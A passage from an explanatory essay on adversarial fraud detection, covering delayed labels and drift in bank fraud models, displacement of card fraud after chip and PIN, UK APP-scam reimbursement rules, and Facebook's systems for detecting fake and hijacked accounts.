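Even then, the bank has labels only for the first day's 200 frauds. If the thieves continue at the same rate, it still lacks labels for the most recent 6,000. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, writes that a fraud label may take between 30 and 180 days to arrive. At 180 days, the bank would lack labels for 36,000 frauds.

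If the thieves switched to a new method every three weeks, the delayed model would learn about each one only after they had dropped it. The old labels could still be useful, because fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them, as Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com report in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021). A model trained only on the latest eight days of delayed labels could have forgotten such a method, much as the simulated spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues forgot a group of innocent words and let the spammer use them again. One remedy is to drop old legitimate payments from the training data but keep old examples of fraud, which are rare enough to take up little space.

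The bank can sometimes respond before the late labels arrive, but only if the new attack gets into the investigators' queue. An investigator who sees just one of the new frauds on the first day may spot the pattern and write a rule against it. Tax and colleagues describe rules as a stopgap that protects the company until the model has learned the new attack.

### Labels for what the model already suspects

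The model's scores largely determine which payments enter the queue and get quick labels, which is a form of selection bias. If a new kind of fraud gets a low score, nobody checks it, and the feedback model is retrained without the quick labels that could raise that score.

Statisticians often correct such bias by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that were unlikely to be selected. The weight is

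weight = P(checked) / P(checked | x, y)

If investigators check one payment in 1,000 overall, a kind of payment that they check one time in ten gets a weight of 0.01, and a kind that they check one time in 10,000 gets a weight of 10. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this weighting on the feedback model, and its alerts became less precise. The payments most likely to be checked were also those most likely to be fraudulent, so the weighting reduced the influence of the most useful examples. It worked when they replaced the investigators' labels with labels for random payments above €500. Weighting cannot make up for a kind of payment that nobody has checked.

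The bank could instead ask investigators to check some payments at random, or those the model is least sure about. Choosing which cases to label in order to improve the model is called active learning. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested both ideas on 12 million payments over 60 days. Investigators had 100 checks a day, and the researchers set aside five of them for these random or uncertain payments.

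Neither idea improved detection. Random checks gave significantly less precise alerts than checking the 100 riskiest payments, and checks on uncertain payments did no better than that baseline. Random checks are inefficient because new fraud is rare. At the invented bank, only one payment in 1,000 uses the new method, so five random checks a day would find one about every 200 days. Checks on uncertain payments would also miss the new fraud if the model gives it a very low fraud score. Sixty days may also have been too short for a rare discovery to improve detection.

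Carcillo and colleagues raised precision by 5.84% without any extra checks. Each day they added 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data and labelled them all legitimate. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, about two of these labels would be wrong. In a second experiment, which combined a feedback model with a delayed one and measured precision by card, the best version of this approach raised precision by 3.21%.

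The random payments correct part of the bias by giving the model examples of ordinary spending. They don't help it recognise a new kind of fraud, and any fraud in the sample is wrongly labelled as genuine. The experiment supports using random payments as an easy way to make alerts more precise, but not as a way to catch fraud that the model has never flagged.

If a bank refuses a payment, the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the bank may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Tax and colleagues describe a common solution, a control group of payments that the company always approves, whatever their score. Suppose a shop would normally block 1,000 payments a day, but approves ten of them at random. If eight of the ten are fraudulent and the average amount is €100, the shop loses €800 a day. In return, it learns that about a fifth of the payments it blocks come from honest customers.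 The shop could reduce the cost by mainly approving payments that are small or that the model is unsure about, but it would have to account for this choice when it used the labels.

### Changes in the calendar and changes in tactics

Some changes in a bank's data have causes other than fraud. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured how much face-to-face card payments in Belgium changed from day to day between March and May 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day, then used it to predict which day other payments came from. Accurate predictions meant that payments on the two days differed.

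The days fell into four groups: working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and weekdays in the school holidays. These groups matched the Belgian calendar almost exactly, so most of the visible change was ordinary drift.

Thieves may still have changed tactics. The study measured changes in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, and honest customers account for nearly all of that. Fraud makes up such a small share of payments that even a complete change of method would hardly have helped the classifier tell two days apart. When the researchers gave a fraud model the type of day as an extra feature, its average score on a measure that combines precision with the share of fraud caught rose only from 0.199 to 0.204, and the score fell in two of the five test weeks.

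Tax and colleagues describe other sources of ordinary drift that are harder to anticipate than the calendar. A company may change its registration page, its payment process or another of its fraud models, such as one that checks customers when they log in. If the new login model stops more thieves, the mix of fraud that reaches the payment model shifts, even though neither the thieves' behavior nor the payment model has changed.

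How quickly the data changes can suggest the cause. Website changes usually take effect all at once, while fraudsters tend to increase successful attacks gradually and reduce those that fail. Companies also often test a website change on some users first. If the data changes only for those users, the website change is probably responsible. These patterns don't always hold. An organised group can start a large attack overnight, and Tax and colleagues list separating platform changes from changes in attacks as an unsolved problem.

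### What a bank can detect before the labels arrive

Despite this difficulty, banks have good reason to look for drift without labels, since doing so could warn them weeks earlier. The usual approach is to test whether recent inputs differ from the training data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, American Express, 2025) presents a method fast enough for very large datasets. The method uses three sets of cases: the training data, a reference set from the same period, and the new data. It divides each set into batches, then measures how far the training batches are from the reference batches and from the new ones. If the two distances differ by more than chance would explain, it reports drift.

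The batches save a lot of computing. Some distance measures compare every case in one set with every case in the other, so comparing two sets of 5,000 cases takes 25 million comparisons. Splitting the sets into 50 pairs of batches of 100 cases each reduces that to 500,000. In simulations with a limited amount of computing time, the batched method detected drift better than the same measures without batches. The simulated data followed simple bell-shaped distributions, which real payments don't, and the simulations didn't include an adversary trying to avoid detection.

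Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any method without labels, misses drift that leaves P(X) unchanged. Solozobov found this limit with online transactions, then confirmed it on 1.37 million consumer loans from an 11-year period. When he altered only the labels, all four of his monitors gave exactly the same readings as before.

Real adversarial drift usually changes the inputs a little, but ordinary variation can hide the change. A monitor sensitive enough to detect the invented bank's 200 new frauds a day would also raise an alarm on every public holiday. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every statistical test for drift gave a highly significant result but none of the changes mattered in practice. In his own experiment, natural changes in the loans pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum in later years, even without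 artificial drift.

A bank can also find early signals outside the model's inputs, such as the number of payments it rejects, the workload of its reviewers and the first few disputes. It can run a second model and check whether their scores begin to diverge. According to Solozobov, the payment company Stripe uses early disputes and the results of identity checks as provisional labels, while its competitor Adyen runs "ghost" models that score live payments without affecting them. Such signals can mislead too. The two models may fail in the same way, and a fall in rejections or alerts may only mean that thieves have moved to another channel.

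Investigators' quick labels may be the best early warning, because they show whether recent payments were fraudulent. But they cover only payments the model has flagged. A drop in precision can show that a known fraud method has disappeared, but not what has replaced it.

### Daily retraining and slow validation

Banks can't wait for proof of drift before they update their models. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, quick labels arrive throughout the day and retraining usually happens once, at the end of the day. Tax and colleagues wrote in 2021 that online businesses had enough computing power to retrain their models daily. Many researchers had concentrated on incremental updates because they assumed that training from scratch would take too much computing power. Daily retraining doesn't shorten the label delay, though, so only the feedback model is trained on any of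 the current week's payments.

Frequent updates also create more opportunities for mistakes. Tax and colleagues point out that a faulty fraud model can bring a company's sales almost to a halt if it stops customers from paying or logging in. They recommend first running a new model in "shadow mode", where it scores every case but does not affect decisions, and then using it for a small group of customers, which engineers call a canary test. They also recommend that the company be able to return quickly to the previous version.

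These precautions can reveal a crash or a sudden jump in blocked payments within minutes, but it takes longer to learn whether the new model catches more fraud. If a bank replaces its model every night and labels take 30 days, it will have deployed 30 newer versions before it has the late labels for the first model's first day.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more cautious policy would do better. Its system retrains only if a drift detector has raised an alarm, enough recent labels are available and performance has measurably declined. If the evidence of drift is strong but the other conditions aren't met, the system alerts a person. Each new model has to pass a two-stage canary test, and if the model fails, the system restores the old version. The study compared this policy with six others on 13 data streams, scoring each by its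 correct predictions minus a penalty for every retraining, alert and rollback.

No policy was best in every case. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies that retrained often did better. When it was high, on four of the streams the cautious system beat periodic retraining, retraining after every drift alarm and never retraining, though only within a certain range of penalties. The canary test often made results worse. With the penalty for retraining set equal to that for one wrong prediction, removing the test improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, presumably because the test had delayed useful updates.

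These results don't show that a bank can skip the tests, because the experiments used general data streams and counted every error equally. For a bank, a bad update that blocks thousands of honest customers could easily cost more than many nights of retraining. The results do suggest that caution has a drawback, which is likely to be greater when opponents change their methods quickly.

According to Solozobov, SR 11-7, guidance on model risk from the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, requires banks to monitor their models continuously and compare their output with actual outcomes. He notes that neither this guidance nor the European Union's AI Act explains how to do this when the outcomes are months away. A bank that retrains daily can report on its inputs and its investigators' findings immediately, but its full comparison with outcomes will always be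 for a model it has already replaced.

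## Fraud that moves when one route is blocked

Retraining a bank's fraud model every night improves its scores only for the payments it receives. Thieves who are blocked can avoid the model by stealing something other than a card payment, choosing a company that has no detection model, or persuading a customer to send the money.

### From stolen cards to stolen loyalty points

Airline tickets appeal to people with stolen card details because they are expensive and arrive electronically. Sellers on online black markets have offered them at 20% to 75% of the normal price. *Displacing big data* (Hutchings, Pastrana and Clayton, 2019), which draws partly on Hutchings's earlier research into the trade, describes how sellers changed their methods as airlines and travel agents improved their checks.

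When a booking looks suspicious, the airline usually asks the card's bank whether the cardholder authorised it. The answer can take a long time, especially across time zones and languages, and the bank has little reason to hurry because the merchant usually bears the loss on a fraudulent online payment. Offenders therefore booked shortly before departure and booked each leg of a journey separately. One-way flights then became a warning sign, and Hutchings later found that offenders often booked a return flight too, even if nobody intended to use it.

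Fraudsters can easily add a return flight to look legitimate, because somebody else pays for it. One-way booking is therefore close to a real example of the penalty-free feature in the simulations by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues. Fraudsters can't give up late booking as easily, because it gets the passenger onto the plane before the bank replies. But an airline that refused every late booking would lose honest customers, and Hutchings and colleagues note that accepting some fraud may be more profitable.

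Other offenders stopped using stolen cards. They took over customers' loyalty accounts and spent the points, or made bookings through businesses' accounts. Some tricked travel agents into revealing their logins for airline booking systems. In 2017, a US court sentenced a man to more than four years in prison for such a scheme, which had produced over $2 million worth of tickets. Offenders who kept using cards advised each other to buy from small travel agencies that couldn't afford fraud detection. Such fraud put some small family-run companies out of business.

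An airline's card model has no card payment to score when a thief pays with stolen points. If he uses a travel agent's login, the agent receives the bill and the booking looks like an ordinary sale. Card fraud could therefore fall while just as many people flew on stolen tickets. The evidence for these methods comes from interviews and black-market posts, so it doesn't show how much fraud moved from one method to another. The trade in stolen tickets seems to continue. SentiLink's *Fraud markets are now selling finished trips to consumers* describes a test purchase that produced a boarding pass for an invented passenger, though nobody tried to fly with it.

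### The Red Queen's race

Offenders who stay with card payments try to resemble the cardholder. Black-market tutorials teach them to match details such as the cardholder's location and language. Some seek inside knowledge by applying for jobs at companies that have it or by looking for employees they can corrupt. An insider could directly give them the kind of information that the spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiments needed thousands of test emails to discover.

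Hutchings and colleagues compare fraud detection to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. A warning sign works until offenders learn to avoid it, and then the company has to find another.

They also say the defender has an advantage because a company knows far more about its customers' behaviour than offenders ever will. A thief can copy a cardholder's city and language, but he is less likely to know what she usually buys and when. Real offenders may also struggle to run enough tests to learn how a system works. The company's knowledge helps most when a thief acts in the customer's place, and less when the customer makes the payment herself.

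### Counterfeit cards after the chip

National figures are a broader test of displacement. A magnetic stripe gives its data to the card reader unencrypted, so a thief can copy the data onto another card. The United Kingdom began replacing stripes with chips in 2002, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Counterfeit Cards Persist* (2025), and in 2004 banks began introducing chip cards that required a PIN. Card issuers also made shops that did not use the new system liable for fraud.

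Losses at UK retailers fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to the trade publication Electronic Payments International. Twenty years after chip and PIN was introduced, UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put the fall in counterfeit fraud at 95%.

In the first few years, much of the fraud seems to have moved abroad and online. UK cards still had magnetic stripes, so thieves could use copies in countries without chip readers, and they could use stolen card numbers online. *UK card fraud on the rise* reported that around 2007, fraud abroad on UK cards rose by 126% in a year and fraud without the card present rose by 44%. American Banker's *Losses Mount As Fraudsters Evade UK Chip Card Protections* gives a rise of 37% for fraud without the card present, and reports that total losses had passed their 2004 peak.

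But the fraud that moved to other routes did not make up for the fraud that was blocked. Total card fraud fell 44%, from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011, according to Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to basics*. It rose to £388 million in 2012, which Finextra attributes to crude methods such as watching people enter their PINs. King (2019), in *Future of US Fraud in Post-EMV Environment*, found that losses from lost and stolen cards rose by nearly 110% between 2010 and 2017, although PINs should have made such cards harder to use.

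UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers the most recent decade:

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £16.3m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Lost and stolen card losses | £96.3m | £95.1m | £104.0m | £109.8m |
| Losses without the card present | £432.3m | £506.4m | £360.5m | £423.5m |
| Cases without the card present | 1.44m | 2.05m | 2.13m | 3.20m |
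| Average loss per such case | £301 | £247 | £169 | £132 |

### Whether online shopping explains the rise

Online fraud would probably have increased even if banks had kept the magnetic stripe, because people were buying more online. But this growth in shopping could explain the whole rise around 2007 only if spending without the card present also grew by 37% to 44% in a year, which is possible at such an early stage of online shopping. The jump in fraud abroad is better evidence of displacement, since UK cardholders are unlikely to have more than doubled their spending abroad in a year.

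Growth in card spending matters even more when comparing losses over the past decade. Total card losses fell by only 4% between 2016 and 2025, but losses as a share of card spending fell by about a third, which implies that spending grew by roughly 40%. Losses without the card present fell by 2% over the same period, so they too must have fallen relative to all card spending.

But the number of such cases more than doubled. UK Finance credits stronger identity checks, including one-time passcodes sent to customers, with reducing the average loss per case. Thieves now trick customers into revealing the passcodes, then use them to make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet.

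The United States adopted chips much later. In late 2014, chip cards made up more than 96% of card transactions in western Europe but only 0.03% in the United States. The Paypers' *US card-not-present fraud higher than counterfeit fraud* reports figures from the analytics company FICO, apparently from before the American changeover, that show card-not-present losses growing twice as fast as counterfeit losses, even though magnetic stripes were still easy to copy. This suggests that part of the British rise would have happened without chips. American cards still carry a stripe as well as a chip, and the Atlanta Fed reported in 2025 that counterfeiting persisted.

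### Payments that customers make themselves

After chip and PIN, fraudsters increasingly relied on deceiving people. PYMNTS's *UK Hit By Card Fraud As Criminals Revert To Rudimentary Tactics* reported the industry's view that better security had driven criminals to trick customers out of their cards, PINs and passwords. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the criminal persuades the customer to transfer the money, so he doesn't need any of these.

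The customer logs in on her own phone, passes the identity checks and confirms the payment, so features such as the device and location look normal. The bank may still notice an unusual amount or a new payee, but legitimate payments, such as a deposit or a builder's bill, can have these features too.

UK customers lost £576.4 million to APP scams in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, according to UK Finance. Losses from unauthorised transactions fell by 5%, to £703.4 million. UK Finance divides APP scams into those where a criminal redirects money meant for a genuine person or organisation, and those where the money reaches the intended payee, who turns out to be dishonest.

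| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payments (false bank staff, police, suppliers or bosses) | £284m | £198m | £139m |
| Dishonest payees (false sales, investments, romances or fees) | £299m | £262m | £437m |
| Total | £583m | £460m | £576m |

Banks have better tools against the first group. The Confirmation of Payee service compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. This can warn somebody who thinks he is paying his solicitor, but not somebody who knows the name on the account and believes the investment is real. Criminals also often ask for small payments first, which don't look unusual. Victims of romance scams make almost ten payments on average.

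Between 2023 and 2025, losses to dishonest payees, such as criminals posing as sellers or investment advisers, grew by £176 million, three times as much as losses from redirected payments fell. Criminals may have moved from redirecting payments to these scams, but that can't account for most of the increase.

Labels also take longer to arrive than for card fraud, because victims may go on believing in the investment for months or years. Data on 594 investment scams suggest that victims take up to 18 months on average to report them.

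### Evidence on generated voices and images

Hutchings and colleagues predicted in 2019 that attackers might use audio and video models of their targets to defeat voice and facial recognition. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection software vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals now use AI to make impersonation scams more convincing and use deepfakes when opening accounts. In BioCatch's data from nine UK financial institutions, scam attempts rose 62% in 2025, but that figure includes scams of every kind. The consumer group Which? also links the rise in scams to AI.

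Losses have fallen in the types of fraud where a cloned voice should be especially useful, so the figures don't show a wave of successful impersonation. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and losses to those posing as a company's boss fell by 53% in 2025 alone. Fraud through telephone banking fell to £7.9 million, the lowest figure on record. UK Finance attributes this to software that recognises customers' voices and to the declining use of telephone banking.

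AI may still be doing harm that does not show in these figures. Warnings to customers could have reduced impersonation scams even as AI-generated voices became more convincing, and criminals could be using generated faces in advertisements for false investments. UK Finance's categories do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not, so the totals neither confirm nor rule out a large effect.

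### Who pays when a customer is deceived

Until October 2024, the UK's code for reimbursing victims of APP scams was voluntary for banks. In 2023, members returned 68% of the money their customers lost, while firms outside the code returned 17%. The bank that received the stolen money generally paid nothing, although it could more easily notice that an account was collecting payments from strangers than the sending bank could.

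The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) then made reimbursement compulsory for many domestic transfers. The victim's bank must normally repay an eligible claim within five business days, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank bears half the cost. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who was not careful enough, but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability materially affected her ability to protect herself. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

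A simplified calculation shows how this changes the reason to detect scams. Suppose a bank acts only to save itself money. It should question a payment of value v when

s · r · v > c

where s is the probability of a scam, r is the share of the loss that the bank bears, and c is the cost of the check, including the annoyance to an honest customer. For a £1,000 payment and a £10 check, the thresholds would be:

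| | Share of loss before | Threshold before | Share of loss after | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's bank, outside the code | 17% | 5.9% | 50% | 2% |
| Victim's bank, in the code | 68% | 1.5% | 50% | 2% |
| Receiving bank | 0% | never | 50% | 2% |

The same scores from the same model would therefore lead to different decisions. The rule gives receiving banks a financial reason to act and strengthens that reason for victims' banks outside the code. For a typical member of the code, it slightly weakens the direct reason to stop an outgoing payment, because another bank now shares the cost.

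The interviews in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, broadly fit this pattern. Members of the code mostly described improving existing controls, and the rule's effect on them was clearest for incoming payments. Firms outside the code more often described new investment. The chief executive of one such firm led a review that resulted in new machine-learning models, closer monitoring of incoming payments and the ability to hold risky ones. The firm said its losses were about half what it had forecast.

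### What happened after October 2024

Frontier Economics counted scams by the date they happened and adjusted for the usual summer peak. In the first year of the rule, monthly losses to scams over Faster Payments, the main UK system for instant transfers, were about 21% lower than in the last nine months of 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. PSR attributes the whole reduction to the policy. Frontier Economics concludes only that the rule was at least partly responsible, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group.

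The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by more than 23%. If the rule worked, the first group should have improved more, because it had the most to lose. But unusually high rates also tend to fall towards the average without any change in policy, so the comparison probably overstates the rule's effect.

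The share of all these losses that firms reimbursed also rose, from 54% to 65%. For claims within the rule, the share was 88% over the first 18 months, according to PSR (2026). Frontier Economics found no evidence that guaranteed refunds made customers careless. In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed.

Some of the fraud may have moved outside the rule. Consumers' losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. If the entire increase were displacement, it would cancel just over half of the £73 million reduction. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began well before the rule, and Frontier Economics' main figures already include many of these payments. Displaced losses matter because the firms' extra costs, £44 million to £56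 million a year, already offset much of the benefit. When Frontier Economics counted all the growth in international losses against the policy and added an estimate for scams not yet reported, the result ranged from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million a year.

The reduction seems to contradict the 19% rise UK Finance reported for 2025. One reason is that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, so its 2025 figure includes many older investment scams. Frontier Economics included only scams that victims reported within six months, to compare periods fairly. UK Finance objects that this misses many investment and romance scams. If criminals switched to scams that take longer to discover, the six-month limit would make them appear to have stopped.

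UK Finance's figures support a smaller reduction. Excluding investment scams, its total was £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025, but losses through international payments, across all scam types, grew by £44 million. Domestic losses other than investment scams therefore probably fell, by about 12% at most. These figures include businesses and use different dates, so they are only a rough check.

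The rule also does not cover the companies through which criminals find their victims. UK Finance reports that 66% of APP scam cases start online and 17% through telecommunications, and complains that only banks have to reimburse customers. Online cases tend to be smaller and account for 32% of losses. By the calculation above, a platform that bears none of the loss has no direct financial reason to pay for checks on its advertisers, though it may have other reasons. The PSR planned a formal consultation on changes to the scheme for December 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

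## Fake and hijacked accounts on Facebook

To find victims on a social network, criminals register fake accounts or hijack real ones. Hijacked accounts are more valuable because the owners' friends trust them. Facebook's engineers have described how they look for both kinds, starting with a 2011 paper about a system that had to react to new attacks within hours.

### An attack in four phases

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), describe software that checked every action on the site, about 25 billion a day. They divide the contest with an attacker into a cycle of four phases:

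| Phase | Starts when | Who controls it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attacker launches a campaign | Attacker | The campaign spreads unnoticed |
| Detect | Facebook notices it | Attacker | Facebook prepares a response while the campaign continues |
| Defence | The response takes effect | Facebook | The campaign fails, but the attacker doesn't know it yet |
| Mutate | The attacker notices | Facebook | The attacker works on a new version |

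The attacker profits during the first two phases and earns little or nothing during the last two. Facebook therefore tries to shorten Attack and Detect and to lengthen Defence and Mutate, until the attacker can no longer make the cycle pay. If he earns r per hour while the campaign works, and each new version costs him k, his average profit per hour is

[r · (Attack + Detect) − k] / (Attack + Detect + Defence + Mutate)

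If r is $100 an hour, k is $400, and each part of the cycle lasts 12 hours, the attacker makes about $33 an hour. If Facebook shortens the first part to 6 hours and lengthens the second to 24, he makes less than $7 an hour.

Speed matters even more when attackers use each stolen account to steal others. Stein and colleagues plot one phishing campaign over about 20 hours. The attacker started with a few accounts and sent messages that linked to a page for stealing passwords. When recipients entered their passwords, he used their accounts to message their friends. Within a couple of hours the campaign was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour and responded immediately, then improved the response as it returned accounts to their owners. The number of messages fell as the attacker lost his accounts. If a campaign like this began with 100 accounts and doubled every two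 hours, it would have 1,600 after eight hours but only 400 after four.

For this reason, Stein and colleagues would accept a less accurate model to get it sooner. They prefer a false-positive rate of 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a rate of 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Their engineers could add features and replace models without restarting the system.

### Making changes expensive

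Stein and colleagues, like Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, judge a feature partly by how hard it would be for an attacker to change. They cite earlier phishers who sent messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of friends of each hijacked account. After Facebook filtered the text, the phishers inserted punctuation, formatting code and images, and spread their messages across more of the site's channels.

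Facebook responded with features based on users' spam reports, signs of the disguise and the network (IP) addresses the messages came from. The address features worked well because the phishers now needed proxies and networks of hijacked computers around the world. By contrast, Stein (2011) described domains and URLs as "cheap" and text as "cheaper" in *Protecting the Graph*, a talk from the same year.

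Attackers can eventually get past even a feature that is expensive to fake. Phishers paid for the proxies and went on logging in to hijacked accounts. Malware didn't need proxies, because it ran on the account owner's computer and so had the right address. One such program, Koobface, was active from 2008 to 2011. When Facebook gave it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, Koobface showed the puzzle to the computer's owner and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved it. Koobface solved about as many CAPTCHAs this way as people normally do.

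Facebook had more success against malware using reports from friends who received the malware's messages. Attackers could file false reports, so the system limited how many reports each user could make and took the reporter's reputation into account.

### Keeping the attacker uninformed

The Defence phase lasts only until the attacker notices that his campaign has stopped working. An error message would tell him at once, so Facebook could instead hide a suspected phishing account's messages from everyone except the sender. This also interferes with the kind of testing Lowd and Meek described for spam filters, because a blocked message looks to its sender like one that got through.

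The attacker can still find out by sending a message to another account he controls, unless Facebook hides its response from that account too. He may also notice that nobody is visiting his phishing page. Hiding the response therefore only delays the discovery. Stein and colleagues don't report how long the delay is, the average length of any phase, or how much abuse the system prevented, so the paper is better evidence of how Facebook designed its defences than of how well they worked.

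### Judging an account by its neighbours

Ten years later, *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) described a Facebook model for detecting abusive accounts that had evaded other defences. The model relies on features that an attacker can't easily control from his own account.

An attacker decides how many friend requests his account sends, for example, but not how many its friends send. Xu and colleagues call the first kind of feature "direct" and the second "deep". Their system looks at the people, groups, devices and network addresses connected to an account, then usually at whatever is connected to those. It summarises their properties with averages, percentiles and similar measures, which gives more than 20,000 features per account. To save computing power, it uses at most 50 neighbours for each feature and draws a new random sample each time it reclassifies the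 account.

Suppose a fake account has 40 friends, all fake accounts one month old. To raise the average age of its friends' accounts to three years, the attacker would have to add about 39 real friends whose accounts were six years old. Most strangers would probably refuse, and a large number of rejected requests is also a warning sign. The attacker would have to repeat this for every fake account he runs, and the average age of friends' accounts is only one of thousands of features.

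The model doesn't use the direct features of the account it is classifying. An experimental spam model had used one such feature, whether the account posted links, and relied on it so heavily that it flagged almost everybody who posted one. Spammers could also evade that model by putting the web address inside a photo. Leaving out direct features also protects young users, whom the model might otherwise penalise because attackers often give fake accounts a young age.

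Xu and colleagues considered how an attacker might respond. He could connect his fake accounts to each other, but an isolated group looks suspicious, and linking it to the rest of the network brings in real accounts he doesn't control. He could also try to get an honest user banned by surrounding her with abusive accounts, but she would have to accept many of their requests. These arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them with simulated attacks.

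The method may also work better on fake accounts than on hijacked ones, which keep their owners' real friends and history. Xu and colleagues included hijacked accounts in the training data but did not report separate results for them.

### Many rough labels and a few careful ones

Training a model with 20,000 features takes a lot of labels, but human reviewers at Facebook may look at hundreds of signals before deciding whether an account is abusive. Xu and colleagues had 240,000 labels from these reviewers, half of them for abusive accounts. They also had about 32 million approximate labels for abusive accounts, which came from simple rules, users' reports and the signatures of known attacks. Reviewers checked a sample of the approximate labels and found that 90% to 95% were correct. For legitimate examples, the researchers used 260 million accounts that Facebook had never acted against.

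They trained the model in two stages:

1. A neural network learned from the approximate labels to recognise four categories of abuse: fake accounts, hijacked accounts, spam and scams. Its last internal layer reduced each account's 20,000 features to 32 numbers.
2. A much smaller model, made of seven decision trees, learned from the careful labels. It used only the 32 numbers, so it needed far fewer examples.

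The first stage can learn from noisy labels because it only has to find useful patterns. The second stage uses the reviewers' judgments to identify abusive accounts.

Xu and colleagues compared this with two simpler models on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. They set each model's threshold so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive:

| Model | Share of abusive accounts caught |
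|---|---|
| Direct features, careful labels | Could not reach 95% precision |
| Deep features, approximate labels | 22% |
| Deep features, both kinds of labels | 50% |

The difference between the last two rows is the gain from the careful labels. Half of the accounts in this test were abusive, which makes high precision much easier to reach than on the real site. If the 95% precision applies to that balanced sample, the model wrongly flagged about 2.6% of legitimate accounts. If only 5% of accounts were abusive, about half of its alerts would then be false.

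### What the model did in use

Facebook evidently chose a stricter threshold for the live system. During a month of measurements, reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the accounts it flagged. They also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts each day and found that 3.8% were abusive on average. By adding back the accounts that the model had caught, Xu and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 5.2% without the model, which means it reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27%.

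The random sample is a strength of this study because it includes accounts that no model had flagged. The estimate of 5.2% is less certain. It assumes that every account the model caught would have existed without it, but attackers often replace accounts they lose, so some of the removed accounts may have been replacements for ones the model had removed earlier.

Before this system, attackers had sometimes adapted to new Facebook defences within hours. During the month of measurements, neither the model's precision nor its contribution to catching abuse visibly declined. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers had not adapted, and credit the deep features. They may be right, but the measurements cover only a month, and the system had been running for more than two years. Facebook also retrained the model regularly, which could have hidden some adaptation. Any account that fooled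 the human reviewers would have counted as legitimate in all these figures.

The model used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, but according to Xu and colleagues, the accounts it removed would have used more. The model also cut the human review work needed to detect abusive accounts by 15% to 20%.

### Testing whether a check stops the right people

Facebook can't simply delete every account it suspects. According to Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (2020), even a system that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day on a site with billions of users. Facebook therefore requires many suspected accounts to pass a check, such as solving a CAPTCHA or confirming a phone number.

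The simplest measure of a check is its clearance rate, the share of suspected accounts that pass. It can't distinguish a check that stops attackers from one that stops everybody else. In this invented example, each check receives 1,000 suspected accounts:

| | Old check | New check A | New check B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts that pass | 300 | 140 | 290 |
| Real users who pass | 320 | 310 | 160 |
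| Clearance rate | 62% | 45% | 45% |

Check A stops mostly fake accounts and check B stops mostly real users, but their clearance rates are identical. Facebook needed to know which accounts had passed, so Kozlov and colleagues developed the following procedure:

1. Facebook randomly gives some suspected accounts the old check and others the new one. The two groups should therefore contain about the same mix of fake and real accounts.
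2. It lets the accounts that pass return to the site, then waits some days to see what they do.
3. A model sorts them into "abusive", "benign" and "empty", the last for accounts that have done too little to judge. It uses signs such as the number of friends, the time spent reading the news feed and reports from other users.
4. If the new check seems to work, human reviewers label a sample of accounts to confirm the result before Facebook adopts it.

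The sorting model never blocks anybody, so attackers can't learn about it by watching what gets them blocked, but it still lost accuracy. In March 2018, 76% of the accounts that the first version classified as benign were benign. Three months later the figure was 25%, mainly because one important signal no longer separated fake accounts from real ones. The second version's precision for abusive accounts fell from 66% to 42% in two months. Kozlov and colleagues suspect that attackers were leaving accounts inactive in response to a separate improvement in detection.

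The final version combined many decision trees and retrained every day on labels from the past few weeks. Between November 2018 and May 2019, its precision fell from 73% to 68% for abusive accounts and from 71% to 61% for benign ones. This decline was much slower, but the study doesn't separate the effect of daily retraining from that of combining trees.

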